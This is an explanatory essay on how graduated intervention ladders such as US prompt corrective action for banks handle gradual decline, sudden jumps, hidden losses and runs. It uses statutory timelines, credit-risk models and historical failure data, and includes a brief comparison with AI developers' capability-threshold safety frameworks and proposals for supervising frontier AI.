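# Gradual Decline and Sudden Failure in Graduated Intervention Ladders

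## How a graduated intervention ladder works and what it assumes about time

A graduated intervention ladder is a rule that ties increasingly strict measures to successive levels, or rungs, of a measured indicator. A trigger, usually a number crossing a threshold, moves a firm onto a rung. The first rungs bring closer monitoring, later ones limit growth and pay, and the last requires closure. The best-known example is prompt corrective action (PCA), which Congress enacted for insured US banks in 1991. AI developers have since written similarly structured frameworks for their own models.

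A ladder needs time to work because someone has to measure the indicator, decide what to do and do it, and the action then has to take effect. The total delay is the response time. The lead time is the time between the firm crossing a trigger and the failure that the trigger was meant to prevent. If the lead time is longer than the response time, the overseer can repair the firm, or at least close it cheaply. Otherwise, the firm fails before the action takes effect.

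### Capital, insolvency and illiquidity

Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets, with $10 million in cash and $90 million in loans. Depositors supplied $92 million of the funding and the owners supplied $8 million. The owners' share is the bank's capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

Suppose borrowers default and the bank loses $5 million. Its assets are now worth $95 million, it still owes depositors $92 million, and its capital is down to $3 million. Another $4 million of losses leaves $91 million of assets against $92 million of debts. The bank is now insolvent, meaning it could not repay everyone even if it sold everything it owned. But an insolvent bank can stay open for years if its depositors don't withdraw their money.

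Illiquidity is a different problem. If depositors at the healthy bank with $8 million of capital ask for $50 million today, the bank can pay $10 million from cash but must raise the other $40 million by selling loans quickly. If buyers pay only 80 cents on the dollar, it has to sell loans with a book value of $50 million, and it loses $10 million on the sale. That loss exceeds its capital, so a solvent bank becomes insolvent within a day. Depositors can foresee this, and each gains by withdrawing before the others, so a run (mass withdrawal) prompts further withdrawals.

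PCA uses capital as a proxy for a bank's risk of failure. Regulators need a proxy because they can't measure that risk directly, as Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former governor of the Federal Reserve, explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* Capital is a reasonable proxy when a bank loses money slowly on bad loans, but in the run described above, the capital ratio looks fine until the selling starts.

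### Why Congress wrote the ladder

The ladder was a response to the savings and loan crisis. Savings and loan associations took short-term deposits and made long-term mortgages at fixed rates. When interest rates jumped in the late 1970s, they had to pay depositors more while their old mortgages earned the same as before. According to *FDICIA After Five Years* (Benston and Kaufman, 1997), the authorities closed, merged or took over more than 900 associations in the seven years to the end of 1990, about a quarter of those in business at the start of the decade. The losses exceeded $100 billion and bankrupted the associations' insurance fund, and a 1989 law provided about $150 billion of taxpayers' money to deal with the insolvent associations.

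A good part of that bill came from waiting. The supervisor, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, cut the capital requirement from 6 to 3 percent of assets and let associations postpone recording losses on assets they had already sold. When an association absorbed an insolvent one, the Board let it record the insolvent association's negative net worth as an asset called goodwill. Benston and Kaufman write that the Board waited because it had too many troubled institutions to deal with at once and its insurance fund had no money to close them. They add that officials feared that admitting the problem would swell the federal deficit and frighten depositors into runs, and hoped that interest rates would come back down.

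Many associations recovered when interest rates fell after 1982, according to some research that Benston and Kaufman cite. Many others had too little capital left to survive the regional recessions that followed, or had gambled to save themselves and lost. Gambling made sense for owners who had already lost their stake, because they would keep any gains while the insurer covered the losses.

Deposit insurance had slowed this process. Without it, according to the same authors, depositors would have run when interest rates rose and forced early closures. Insured depositors had no reason to leave, and the supervisor had no need to hurry. The reformers therefore had in mind an institution that could deteriorate for years while staying open.

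George Benston and George Kaufman, both finance professors, had published their remedy in 1988 under the name structured early intervention and resolution. It set tripwires at capital ratios of, for example, 10, 6 and 3 percent, with assets at market value. Above 10 percent a bank would face minimal supervision. Between 6 and 10 percent the authorities could restrict its growth and dividends, and below 6 percent they would have to impose harsher sanctions. Below 3 percent they would have to sell, merge or liquidate it quickly, while its capital was still positive. That last step was meant to spare the public any cost, which Kaufman (1997), in *Preventing Banking Crises in the Future*, equates with the part of failed banks' negative net worth that healthy banks do not pay. The cost is zero if every bank closes with something left for its owners. The higher tripwires were "speed bumps" to slow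 a weak bank's deterioration and give its owners a reason to raise capital or sell out before the authorities stepped in.

The move from "may" to "must" was aimed at supervisors as much as at banks, because supervisors had used their discretion badly in the 1980s. A contributor to the symposium volume of *History of the Eighties* reads the decade differently. The book was published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and winds up failed banks. The contributor estimated that compulsory early closure would have saved little relative to the FDIC's total costs in those years, because supervisors had mostly restricted troubled banks before the 1991 triggers would have obliged them to. This finding covers only FDIC-insured banks, while the case for compulsion rests mainly on savings and loan associations, which had a separate insurer. Still, it raises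 the possibility that capital triggers fire after an attentive examiner already knows a bank is in trouble.

### The five rungs

The statute, section 1831o of title 12 of the U.S. Code, names five capital categories and leaves most of the thresholds to the banking agencies. *Capital measures and capital categories*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists the current thresholds for national banks. The leverage ratio compares capital with total assets, while the risk-based ratios compare it with assets adjusted for risk, so that a safe asset counts for less than its full value.

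| Category | Total risk-based ratio | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | No dividend that would leave the bank undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | The same |
| Undercapitalized | below 8% | below 4% | Capital restoration plan; limits on growth, acquisitions and new branches |
| Significantly undercapitalized | below 6% | below 3% | Forced share sale or merger, caps on deposit rates, dismissal of managers |
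| Critically undercapitalized | tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | (same test) | Receiver or a documented alternative within 90 days |

Two narrower risk-based measures have their own thresholds, and a bank that falls short on any one measure is classified as undercapitalized. When a bank is significantly undercapitalized, the agency must take at least one action from a statutory list. The law creates a presumption in favor of three of them: making the bank sell shares or merge, restricting its dealings with affiliates, and capping the interest it pays on deposits. The 2 percent threshold for closing a bank is the lowest that Congress allowed the agencies to choose, and is below the 3 percent that Benston and Kaufman had suggested.

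The rungs are close together. Judged only by the leverage ratio and the closing line, the $100 million bank from the earlier example would leave the top category after losing about $3.2 million and reach the bottom one after losing about $6.1 million, assuming all its capital is tangible equity. The difference is about 3 percent of its assets. Losing that much over two years would give the supervisor several months on each rung, but a single write-down of that size would take the bank from top to bottom between two reports.

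### The ladder's own clocks

The first delay is the reporting cycle. Banks file a balance sheet and income statement, the Call Report, every calendar quarter. The FDIC's *Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income (Call Report) for Second Quarter 2026* (2026), a letter from the three federal banking agencies, gives banks 30 days after the quarter ends to file, or 35 days for some banks with foreign offices. The eCFR's *Prompt Corrective Action*, the FDIC's rule for the banks it supervises, moves a bank to a lower category when the bank has notice of that category, rather than on the day its capital falls. The due date of the Call Report counts as notice.

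The FDIC can give notice faster by writing to the bank or delivering an examination report. *Evidence of Improved Monitoring and Insolvency Resolution after FDICIA* reports that the 1991 law made examinations more frequent. A bank must also tell the FDIC within 15 days of any material event that would put it in a lower category. This requirement matters for sudden losses, but it relies on the bank to recognize and report them.

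An undercapitalized bank generally has 45 days from notice to submit a capital restoration plan, and the agency generally has 60 days to act on it, though the FDIC may extend its own deadline. Under the FDIC's rule, a bank that files no plan, or whose plan the FDIC rejects, faces the measures for significantly undercapitalized banks. Once a bank falls to the bottom category, critically undercapitalized, the agency has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who winds the bank up, or a conservator, who runs it in the hope of saving it. The agency can take some other action instead if the FDIC agrees and the agency documents why the alternative is better, but that decision lapses after 90 days unless the agency renews it. The agency must appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalized, on average, during the calendar quarter beginning 270 days after it reached that category. It may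 still hold off if the bank has positive net worth and improving results, and the heads of the agency and the FDIC both certify that they do not expect the bank to fail.

The table below applies these deadlines to an imaginary bank whose capital drops one category each quarter, starting with the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026. In this example, the bank and its agency use all the time they have.

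| Date | Event | Days since first bad quarter-end |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2026 | Quarter ends with the bank below 8 percent | 0 |
| October 30, 2026 | Call Report due; bank is undercapitalized | 30 |
| December 14, 2026 | Capital restoration plan due | 75 |
| January 30, 2027 | Next report due; bank is significantly undercapitalized | 122 |
| February 12, 2027 | Agency's answer to the plan due | 135 |
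| April 30, 2027 | Next report due; bank is critically undercapitalized | 212 |
| July 29, 2027 | Deadline for a receiver or a documented alternative | 302 |
| June 30, 2028 | End of the first full calendar quarter starting at least 270 days after April 30, 2027 | 639 |

The descent takes about ten months if the agency appoints a receiver at the first deadline, and about twenty-one if it keeps renewing an alternative until the backstop. Both periods are almost three months longer if the bank's capital fell below the line just after the June report rather than just before the September one.

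In January and February 2027, the bank reaches the second bad rung about two weeks before the agency must respond to the plan the bank wrote on the first. A decline of one category per quarter is too fast for the plan to work, even when every participant meets every deadline. Raising new capital or selling the bank takes more time after the agency approves the plan.

These dates are outer limits, and a capable agency can act sooner. The limits on dividends, growth and expansion need no decision and apply as soon as the bank has notice. They stop a weak bank from making itself weaker, which helps when the decline is slow but not when depositors are leaving. The calculation also starts from the day the reported ratio falls, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, warns in *Bank Supervision* (2024) that capital measures can lag other signs of a bank's health.

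### Two legal routes around the rungs

An agency can act before a bank's capital ratio falls. The statute lets it treat a bank more strictly than the bank's ratios require if it finds, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, that the bank is in an unsafe or unsound condition, or if the bank is engaged in an unsafe or unsound practice. The regulations define such a practice as a less-than-satisfactory examination rating for asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity that the bank has not corrected. The Federal Reserve's version, the eCFR's *Capital measures and capital category definitions*, also includes sensitivity to market risk, which covers losses from changing interest rates. The law therefore allows an agency to move a bank down the ladder when it has plenty of capital but poor access to cash.

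An agency can reclassify a well capitalized bank only as adequately capitalized, a category in which the bank needs no capital restoration plan and may keep growing. The agency can subject an adequately capitalized bank to some of the restrictions for undercapitalized ones, again without requiring a capital restoration plan. It cannot reclassify any bank as critically undercapitalized, so this power never leads to the rung where closure is compulsory. The reclassification hearing also takes time.

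Closure outside the ladder is much quicker. Federal law allows a bank to be put into conservatorship or receivership on several grounds, including that it is likely to be unable to pay its obligations or meet its depositors' demands in the normal course of business. A bank can meet that description with any capital ratio. Under 12 USC 1821, the FDIC can appoint itself receiver on any of the listed grounds, after consulting the bank's other supervisors, if this is necessary to reduce a loss or the risk of a loss to the insurance fund. Under 12 USC 203, the Comptroller of the Currency can appoint a conservator for a national bank without prior notice or a hearing, and the bank then has 20 days to challenge the appointment in court. States have their own powers. When California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, it cited inadequate liquidity and insolvency, according to GAO.

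The milder step therefore requires more procedure. An agency must offer a bank a hearing to downgrade it one category for bad liquidity management, but it can seize the bank the same day if the bank cannot pay its debts. US law lets supervisors act fast, but when the problem is something other than capital, it does not impose the duty to act that the 1991 reform was meant to create. Relying on emergency closure also defeats the purpose of the upper rungs, which was to fix the bank while it was still worth fixing.

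### The counterpart in AI development

AI developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. If tests show that a model could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, for instance, the developer might have to protect the model's files better against theft and block certain uses before releasing it. The tests play the same role as the Call Report, except that the requirements tighten as a model's abilities grow rather than as a bank's capital shrinks. The larger difference is that Congress and the banking agencies wrote PCA and outside supervisors enforce it, whereas AI developers write their own frameworks and, for the most part, judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold.

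Peter Wills, writing for the research organization GovAI, proposes an outside overseer modeled on the bank supervisor. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision (Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*). Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff and learn of new capabilities before the public does. They would have a graduated set of responses, from spreading good practice to delaying a release, requiring changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoking a license. Wills prefers discretion to fixed rules because the technology changes quickly and many of the gravest risks are still speculative. He concedes that supervisors may defer to an industry that pays far better than the government, use their discretion arbitrarily, or become a target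 for hackers. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he would allow supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal and the goal outweighs the dangers of official discretion. The savings and loan crisis is a difficult case for this proposal, because the Bank Board also had discretion and used it to delay action for most of a decade. Benston and Kaufman responded by proposing fixed triggers, which bind the supervisor but depend on someone choosing the right indicator in advance.

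Whether it relies on discretion or fixed triggers, a graduated ladder assumes that a firm or model stays on each rung long enough for someone to act. Even a supervisor with full access has to notice a change before the harm occurs, and a trigger has to produce a reading by then. For banks, the statutory deadlines put the time needed at months per rung. AI developers choose their own testing schedules, and a new training run can change a model's abilities between tests.

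## Steady decline, hidden decline and sudden jumps

When a firm declines at a steady speed, its time on a rung is the distance to the next rung divided by that speed. For the rung to be useful, that time has to exceed the response time, which gives the timing condition:

distance to the next rung ÷ speed of decline > response time

A bank that loses capital equal to 1 percent of its total assets each quarter takes about 91 days to fall from one PCA leverage-ratio line to the next, because the lines are one percentage point apart. Once it drops below 4 percent, automatic limits on growth start 30 days after the quarter ends. If the bank crosses that line just before the quarter ends, the limits start about two months before it reaches the next line. If it crosses just afterwards, nobody measures its capital for another 91 days, so the limits start around day 121, a month after it has reached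 the next line.

The capital restoration plan takes even longer. The agency's answer can come 135 days after the quarter ends, or about 226 days after the bank fell below the capital threshold. Rungs one point apart therefore leave time for an approved plan only if the bank loses less than about 0.4 points a quarter.

Suppose a bank with 12 percent capital loses ten points in one day. It starts the day seven points above the threshold for well capitalized banks and ends it at the threshold for closure. It spends no time on the rungs in between, so no response could be fast enough. The same loss would make a bank with 8 percent capital insolvent before anyone had a reason to examine it.

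Over thirty months, a bank that loses one point of capital a quarter has the same average speed of decline as one that loses ten points in a day. The timing condition should therefore use how much a bank can lose within one response time, rather than the average.

### Continuous decline in full view

A ladder works best when a firm's value moves without jumps and someone watches it constantly. Credit-risk theorists describe this case with first-passage models, in which a firm defaults the first time the value of its assets falls to a barrier. *Valuing Corporate Securities* (Black and Cox, 1976) analyzed a bond with a safety covenant, a clause that gives bondholders the whole firm as soon as its value falls to a specified level.

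In their model, the firm's value follows a diffusion, which means it moves randomly but never skips a value (Mason 1977, *Risky Debt, Jump Processes and Safety Covenants*). A firm that falls from 100 to 80 must pass through 90 on the way. The bondholders therefore take over exactly at the barrier and receive assets worth that much.

The bondholders' loss depends on the height of the barrier. Suppose the firm owes $92 million in a year and the riskless interest rate is 5 percent. The debt is worth about $87.5 million today, because that sum would grow to $92 million by the due date. If bankruptcy itself is free, as the model assumes, the bondholders lose nothing with the barrier at $87.5 million, but they lose $7.5 million with it at $80 million, however carefully they watch the firm. Benston and Kaufman's promise of closure at no cost to the public rests on the same logic. It holds if a bank's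 value moves continuously and its supervisor can see that value, because the bank then passes every tripwire above zero before it becomes insolvent.

A continuous path fixes the order in which a bank crosses its thresholds, but it doesn't guarantee much time between them. Suppose a bank has just reached PCA's closing line of 2 percent, and its asset value has no trend and a volatility of 5 percent a year. The chance that it becomes insolvent within the agency's 90 days is about 42 percent, compared with about 4 percent if volatility is 2 percent. These illustrative figures come from the standard formula for a random walk without drift, 2N(−d/(σ√T)), where d is the distance to insolvency, σ the volatility, T the time and N the cumulative normal distribution.

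### Jumps over the barrier

If value moves continuously, an overseer can improve safety by checking more often. At an annual volatility of 5 percent, value typically moves 2.5 percent in a quarter, 0.7 percent in a week and 0.3 percent in a trading day. An overseer who checked every evening would almost always catch a declining bank within a fraction of a percentage point of the threshold.

Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, explains why this fails when prices jump. He considers an investor who offsets the risk of an option by trading the underlying share at intervals. The remaining risk shrinks to zero as the intervals get shorter if the share price moves continuously, but a price that jumps can change by an extraordinary amount in any interval, however short. The reasoning applies to anyone who can act only at intervals, including a bank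 supervisor.

Merton also writes that an investor who has sold options and hedged them in the usual way earns slightly more than the expected return most of the time, but takes a comparatively large loss when a jump occurs. A higher estimate of ordinary volatility would not have protected the investor, because no finite volatility accounts for the jump. A supervisor who judges a bank's worst possible loss from a run of quiet years risks making the same error.

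Black and Cox had already noticed that a firm's value could jump below their barrier without touching it. Mason priced the bond in that case. In his model, bondholders still take over the firm when its value is at or below the barrier, but they may receive less than the barrier amount.

Zhou (1997), in *A Jump-Diffusion Approach to Modeling Credit Risk and Valuing Defaultable Securities*, put both kinds of movement into one equation:

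dV/V = (μ − λν)dt + σdZ + (Π − 1)dY

Here V is the value of the firm, μ its expected growth rate and σdZ the ordinary random fluctuation. The last term in the equation represents jumps and is usually zero. Jumps arrive λ times a year on average, and each multiplies the firm's value by a random factor Π. Subtracting λν, where ν is the average of Π − 1, keeps the overall expected growth rate at μ. A firm in this model can default after a slow decline or because of one sudden loss.

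Zhou compares two extreme firms to show how much the difference between diffusion and jumps matters. Both are worth twice their default threshold, and the value of each has a variance of 0.035 a year. The first firm's value changes only by diffusion, while the second's changes only by enormous jumps that arrive once a century on average.

| | Default within 1 year | Default within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
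| Diffusion only | 0.01% | 11.6% |
| Jumps only | 0.36% | well under 10% |

The firm that jumps is less likely to fail over a decade, because it will probably not jump at all in that time. But it is 36 times as likely to fail within the year, when a ladder has the least time to work. These are the risk-adjusted probabilities that investors use for pricing. They are often higher than real default rates, so the comparison matters more than the levels.

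Jumps also make each default more expensive. In one of Zhou's examples, which holds total volatility constant, creditors lose 40 percent on average when there are no jumps and about 65 percent when the jumps are large. Losses rise because some firms land well below the threshold. A closing rung has the same weakness. PCA's 2 percent line covers an overshoot of two points, and depositors or their insurer bear any loss beyond that.

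### Surprise without a jump

A default can also surprise creditors when the firm has declined without sudden jumps. In *Term Structures of Credit Spreads with Incomplete Accounting Information*, Duffie and Lando (2001) model a firm whose owners always know the value of its assets, while its bondholders see only occasional, inaccurate accounts. The owners close the firm when its assets fall so far that keeping it going is no longer worth their money.

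In Duffie and Lando's numerical example, a firm's assets start at 100, and its owners let it default if they fall to 78. A year ago, accurate accounts put the assets at 86.3, and this year's accounts show 86.3 again. If this year's figure is exact, the probability of default within the next year is about 2.9 percent. If it has a standard error of 10 percent, the probability is about 6.7 percent, because the true value may already be close to 78. Duffie and Lando assumed the 10 percent and had no evidence of how inaccurate real accounts are. Much smaller errors matter for a bank. If a bank with 8 percent capital overvalues its assets by 1 percent, it is hiding the loss of about an eighth of its capital.

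The difference is greatest over short periods. Suppose time passes in small steps of length h, and in each step the logarithm of the firm's value moves up or down by σ√h. To default in the next step, the firm must be one step above the barrier. Bondholders don't know the firm's position, but they can work out the probability density of each possible position. The density is zero at the barrier, because a firm there would already have defaulted, and rises from there with some slope s. One step above the barrier, it is about sσ√h. Multiplying this by the step width, σ√h, gives a probability of about sσ²h that the firm is there. Half of the time the next move is downward, so the probability of default in that step is ½sσ²h, and the default rate per unit of time is ½σ²s.

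That rate is positive however short the period. If bondholders could see that the firm was above the barrier, the rate would be zero, because a continuous path takes time to reach it. Inaccurate accounts therefore create a constant risk of immediate default, even though the firm's value cannot jump.

Probability theory calls a default date predictable if an observer could define a series of warnings that closes in on it, such as the first time the firm is within 10 percent of the barrier, then 1 percent, then 0.1 percent. The date is totally inaccessible if no series of warnings before it ever closes in on it. An observer may know that such a default is likely, and even know the rate at which it occurs, but has no warning of the date. In Duffie and Lando's model, the same default is predictable for the owners and totally inaccessible for the bondholders because the two groups can observe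 different things. Duffie and Lando point out that default in Zhou's model is neither, because the firm may slide to the barrier with warnings or jump over it without any.

"Predictable" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. The date of a default counts as predictable even if the whole series of warnings arrives in the last hour before it.

Benzoni, Garlappi and Goldstein (2019), in *Asymmetric Information, Dynamic Debt Issuance, and the Term Structure of Credit Spreads*, object that the firm in Duffie and Lando's model cannot borrow again after its first bond issue. Real firms can, and a manager who privately learns bad news can use new debt to pay the old. The owners gain by waiting, since they get nothing in a default and the business may recover. In the 2019 model, a firm therefore never defaults by surprise while lenders are willing to lend. On the day it reaches its borrowing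 limit, it may fail at once, because the manager can no longer use new loans to hide losses.

The paper shows that US corporate bond data are consistent with this. Among firms that defaulted between 1985 and 2017, the average amount of outstanding bonds grew fourfold from ten years before default to about one year before, then leveled off. Leverage was about 45 percent five years before default and 80 percent one year before. Only 0.11 percent of firms with an investment-grade credit rating (a rating in the safer half of the scale) filed for bankruptcy within a year of receiving it. These averages don't prove that managers were concealing anything, since a struggling firm would also borrow more with its lenders' full knowledge. But they suggest that many corporate failures that seemed sudden had developed over a long period and were partly visible in advance.

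In an intervention ladder, this kind of hidden decline means that the indicator has failed. If a firm pays every bill on time while its debt grows, it looks healthy to an overseer who tracks missed payments, but an overseer who tracks total debt would see it weaken for years. Indicators can also miss improvement, as when a neural network makes progress internally before its test scores rise.

### Runs and critical points

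A bank can also fail within days because its depositors change their behavior, even if its value moves continuously and in full view. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the standard account of how this happens to a sound bank. In the paper's model, a bank promises depositors their money on demand but invests it in projects that pay well only if they run to completion.

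Suppose 100 people each deposit $1 in a bank, which invests the money. The investments return $1.50 per dollar if the bank holds them to the end and $1 if it has to sell them early. The bank promises $1.10 to anyone who withdraws early, and it expects 20 people to need their money early. Paying them costs $22. The other $78 grows to $117, so each of the 80 people who wait receives about $1.46 and has no reason to withdraw early.

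But the bank cannot pay everyone early, because it has $100 and has promised $110. If 73 or more people withdraw, so little remains invested that those who wait get less than $1.10 each. Anyone who expects that many withdrawals does better by withdrawing too, and if all 100 expect this, the bank pays the first 90 in full and runs out of money. Both outcomes are self-fulfilling, and they differ only in what depositors expect of one another, since the investments are equally good in each. Diamond and Dybvig showed that deposit insurance can remove the bad outcome, because a depositor who is certain of being paid doesn't care what the others do.

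Their model does not explain when depositors switch from one expectation to the other. Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, explain this by making the returns on the bank's investments uncertain and giving each depositor a slightly different private estimate of the bank's condition. A depositor with a bad estimate infers that others have probably received bad ones too. As a result, there is only one equilibrium, in which each depositor who can wait withdraws if their estimate is below a critical value and stays if it is above.

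Suppose the critical value corresponds to 4 percent capital and each estimate is within a tenth of a point of the truth. At 4.1 percent, only those who need their money withdraw, but at 3.9 percent everyone does. A bank losing one point of capital a quarter would go from calm to a full run in about 18 days. The change would be even faster if the estimates were more accurate.

In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, a bank just below the critical value can fail even though it would have survived if depositors had stayed. A gradual decline can therefore cause a sudden failure. Historical evidence is needed to tell whether real runs mostly strike banks like this or banks that were already insolvent. The critical value also rises with the amount the bank promises to early withdrawers, so the danger depends on the bank's funding as well as its capital. If a ladder measures only capital, depositors could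 leave before the bank reaches the first rung.

### Whether tipping points give warning

Some systems show statistical signs that a tipping point is near. *Early-warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte, Brock and colleagues, 2009) reviewed evidence from mathematical models, ecosystems and climate records. Many systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, an effect called critical slowing down. For example, a lake close to turning murky takes longer to clear after each storm.

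When a system recovers more slowly from disturbances, successive readings become more alike and their variance increases. Suppose a fraction φ of each disturbance is still present at the next measurement, and every period adds a new random shock of the same size. The variance is then proportional to 1/(1 − φ²), so raising φ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases it about fourfold. An observer can look for both effects without knowing where the tipping point is.

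The signs are absent when a large outside shock pushes a system over the edge before its recovery has slowed. They are also useless if conditions change faster than the observer can collect data. Ten years of quarterly Call Reports contain only forty readings, far too few to detect a change in φ over the last few. Variance also rises when the shocks get larger, which can cause false alarms.

The theory of runs gives little reason to expect such signs at banks. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, depositors can change their expectations without any change in the bank. In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, depositors act only once, so there is no sequence of small disturbances and recoveries to measure. Daily withdrawals at a real bank might still show growing nervousness, but neither model implies this, so it would have to be established from data.

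### Telling the causes apart afterwards

Suppose a bank reports 8 percent capital in March and closes in May. A sudden jump to failure, a hidden decline or a run could explain this, and each leaves different evidence.

| Cause | Evidence that identifies it | What would have given more warning |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | The loss did not exist in March | Little; only a larger cushion would have helped |
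| Hidden decline | The loss existed in March, but the reported ratio left it out | More accurate accounts or a better indicator |
| Run | The bank could have paid its debts in March if depositors had stayed | Data on how many depositors could leave, and how fast |

The causes often combine. If depositors discover a hidden loss, they may run, and the bank may then suffer a sudden further loss on the assets it sells to pay them. In such a case the date of closure shows very little about when the trouble began. To judge whether there was time to act, an overseer has to find out when the first loss occurred and when someone could have seen it.

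### How much margin a trigger needs

The timing condition can also show where to set a trigger. The safety margin is the distance between the level that prompts action and the level considered dangerous. The following formula and figures are derived here for illustration and do not come from a published source.

In the worst case, the indicator falls past the trigger just after a measurement. The firm then declines unobserved until the next measurement, and continues to decline until the overseer's response takes effect. At some point in that period it may also suffer a jump. The margin has to cover all of this:

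safety margin = speed of change × (measurement interval + response time) + largest plausible jump

For the bank that loses one point a quarter, the measurement interval is one quarter and the response time for a capital restoration plan is about one and a half quarters. The table below shows cases with different numbers.

| Case | Speed (points per quarter) | Measurement interval (quarters) | Response time (quarters) | Largest jump (points) | Margin needed (points) |
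|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decline | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Slow decline, monthly reports | 1 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Fast decline | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Slow decline and a possible jump | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| The same, with constant measurement and an instant response | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Under PCA, a bank must submit a plan when its capital falls below 4 percent, and regulators close it at 2 percent. That two-point gap is slightly less than the slow decline requires. Faster reporting and decisions reduce the first part of the margin, and would remove it if both were instant. They don't reduce the second part, for the reason Merton gave. A ladder that has to withstand a ten-point loss needs ten points of margin even with constant monitoring.

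The formula assumes the overseer knows the speed of decline. If the bank's assets fluctuate without a trend, at a volatility of 2 percent a year, the margin must be about four points to limit the risk of reaching the dangerous level to 1 percent over the same two and a half quarters. If the accounts may be inaccurate, the margin must also increase by as much as the reported ratio might exceed the true one. For an indicator that becomes more dangerous as it rises, such as an AI model's ability to help with an attack, the same calculation gives how far below the dangerous level the trigger must be.

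The largest plausible jump is the hardest number to estimate, because a record without jumps gives almost no information about how large one would be. In Zhou's example of a firm that suffers one jump a century, an overseer with ten years of data has about a 90 percent chance of having seen none.

For a run, the dangerous level of capital is the one at which depositors leave. If that level is 4 percent, a bank losing one point a quarter needs a trigger at 6.5 percent, above the 5 percent leverage ratio at which PCA already counts a bank as well capitalized. Once a run has started, the bank needs cash, so its margin has to be in cash, which capital ratios don't measure. The bank described earlier, with $92 million of deposits and $10 million of cash, would be $13 million short if a quarter of its deposits left in a day.

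## How slowly most US banks have failed since 1863

Most US banks that failed had been getting visibly weaker for years. The broadest evidence comes from *Failing Banks* (2025), by the economists Sergio Correia (Richmond Fed), Stephan Luck (New York Fed) and Emil Verner (MIT). It draws on the balance sheets of about 37,000 banks between 1863 and 2024, more than 5,000 of which failed.

Their data cover national banks, which have a federal rather than a state charter, annually from 1863 to 1941, and every commercial bank from 1959 to 2024. For the early period, they mostly study failures up to 1934, when federal deposit insurance began to operate. Insurance prevents many runs, so a study of modern failures alone would understate the damage runs can do.

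The data also omit state-chartered banks from the early period, and by the 1930s these and other lenders held more than half of the market. Savings and loan associations are missing from the modern period, although Congress wrote PCA because of their collapse. An early bank counts as failed only if the Comptroller of the Currency appointed a receiver, so a bank that stopped paying depositors during a panic and reopened a few weeks later does not count.

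### The ten years before failure

Correia and colleagues measure a bank's condition in three ways. The first is insolvency risk, for which they use retained profits as a share of capital in the early period and net income as a share of assets in the modern one. The second is noncore funding, which costs a bank more than ordinary deposits and which lenders withdraw more readily when they get worried. In the modern data, it consists of time deposits, which have a fixed term, and borrowing from other institutions. The third is the bank's asset growth over the previous three years.

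A typical failing bank's assets grow by 34 percent after inflation between ten and three years before failure, then shrink over the last two years. In the modern period, most of the growth is in real estate loans. Bad loans follow, and their share of all lending rises by about 10 percentage points in the last five years. Capital falls by about 8 percent of assets. Noncore funding rises by 18 percent of assets over the decade, partly because a bank with losses has to pay more for funding. Insured deposits also increase during this time.

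Banks are most likely to fail when they have both poor earnings and expensive funding. In both periods, 27 percent of banks in the worst 5 percent on both measures failed within three years. The average for all banks was 2.5 percent in the early period and 1 percent in the modern one.

### How accurately the accounts predict failure

A simple regression combined these measures with economic growth, inflation and the bank's age. Its accuracy is measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen bank that fails than to a randomly chosen one that survives. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The out-of-sample figures come from predicting each year's failures using only data from earlier years.

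| Failure within | 1863–1934, in sample | 1863–1934, out of sample | 1959–2024, in sample | 1959–2024, out of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.864 | 0.851 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| 3 years | 0.799 | 0.810 | 0.889 | 0.869 |
| 5 years | 0.739 | 0.775 | 0.831 | 0.805 |

The model loses little accuracy out of sample, and it works about equally well for large and small banks. But its measures were chosen with hindsight, so a forecaster at the time would probably have done somewhat worse.

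Even an accurate ranking produces many false alarms, because failure is rare. At a threshold that flags 10 percent of the modern banks that survive, the model also flags 92 percent of those that fail. In an average year, about 34 of every 10,000 banks failed. The model would flag 31 of them, along with almost 1,000 banks that did not fail that year, so only about 3 percent of the flagged banks would fail. That is accurate enough for the upper rungs of a ladder, where the overseer only examines a bank more often or stops its dividends, but far too inaccurate to justify closing every flagged bank.

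The model also predicts waves of failures. Its predictions account for 81 percent of the variation in the yearly failure rate since 1970. They were least accurate during the Great Depression, when more banks failed than the model predicted from their accounts. Correia and colleagues suggest that banks may have damaged one another through chains of losses, forced sales and spreading withdrawals. An intervention ladder that assesses each bank separately would miss this damage.

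### Runs usually closed banks that were already insolvent

Runs were common before deposit insurance. Between 1880 and 1934, failing banks lost an average of 14 percent of their deposits between their last report and their failure, and a quarter of them lost more than 20 percent. Since 1993 the average loss has been 2.5 percent, and only 3 percent of failing banks have lost more than 20 percent.

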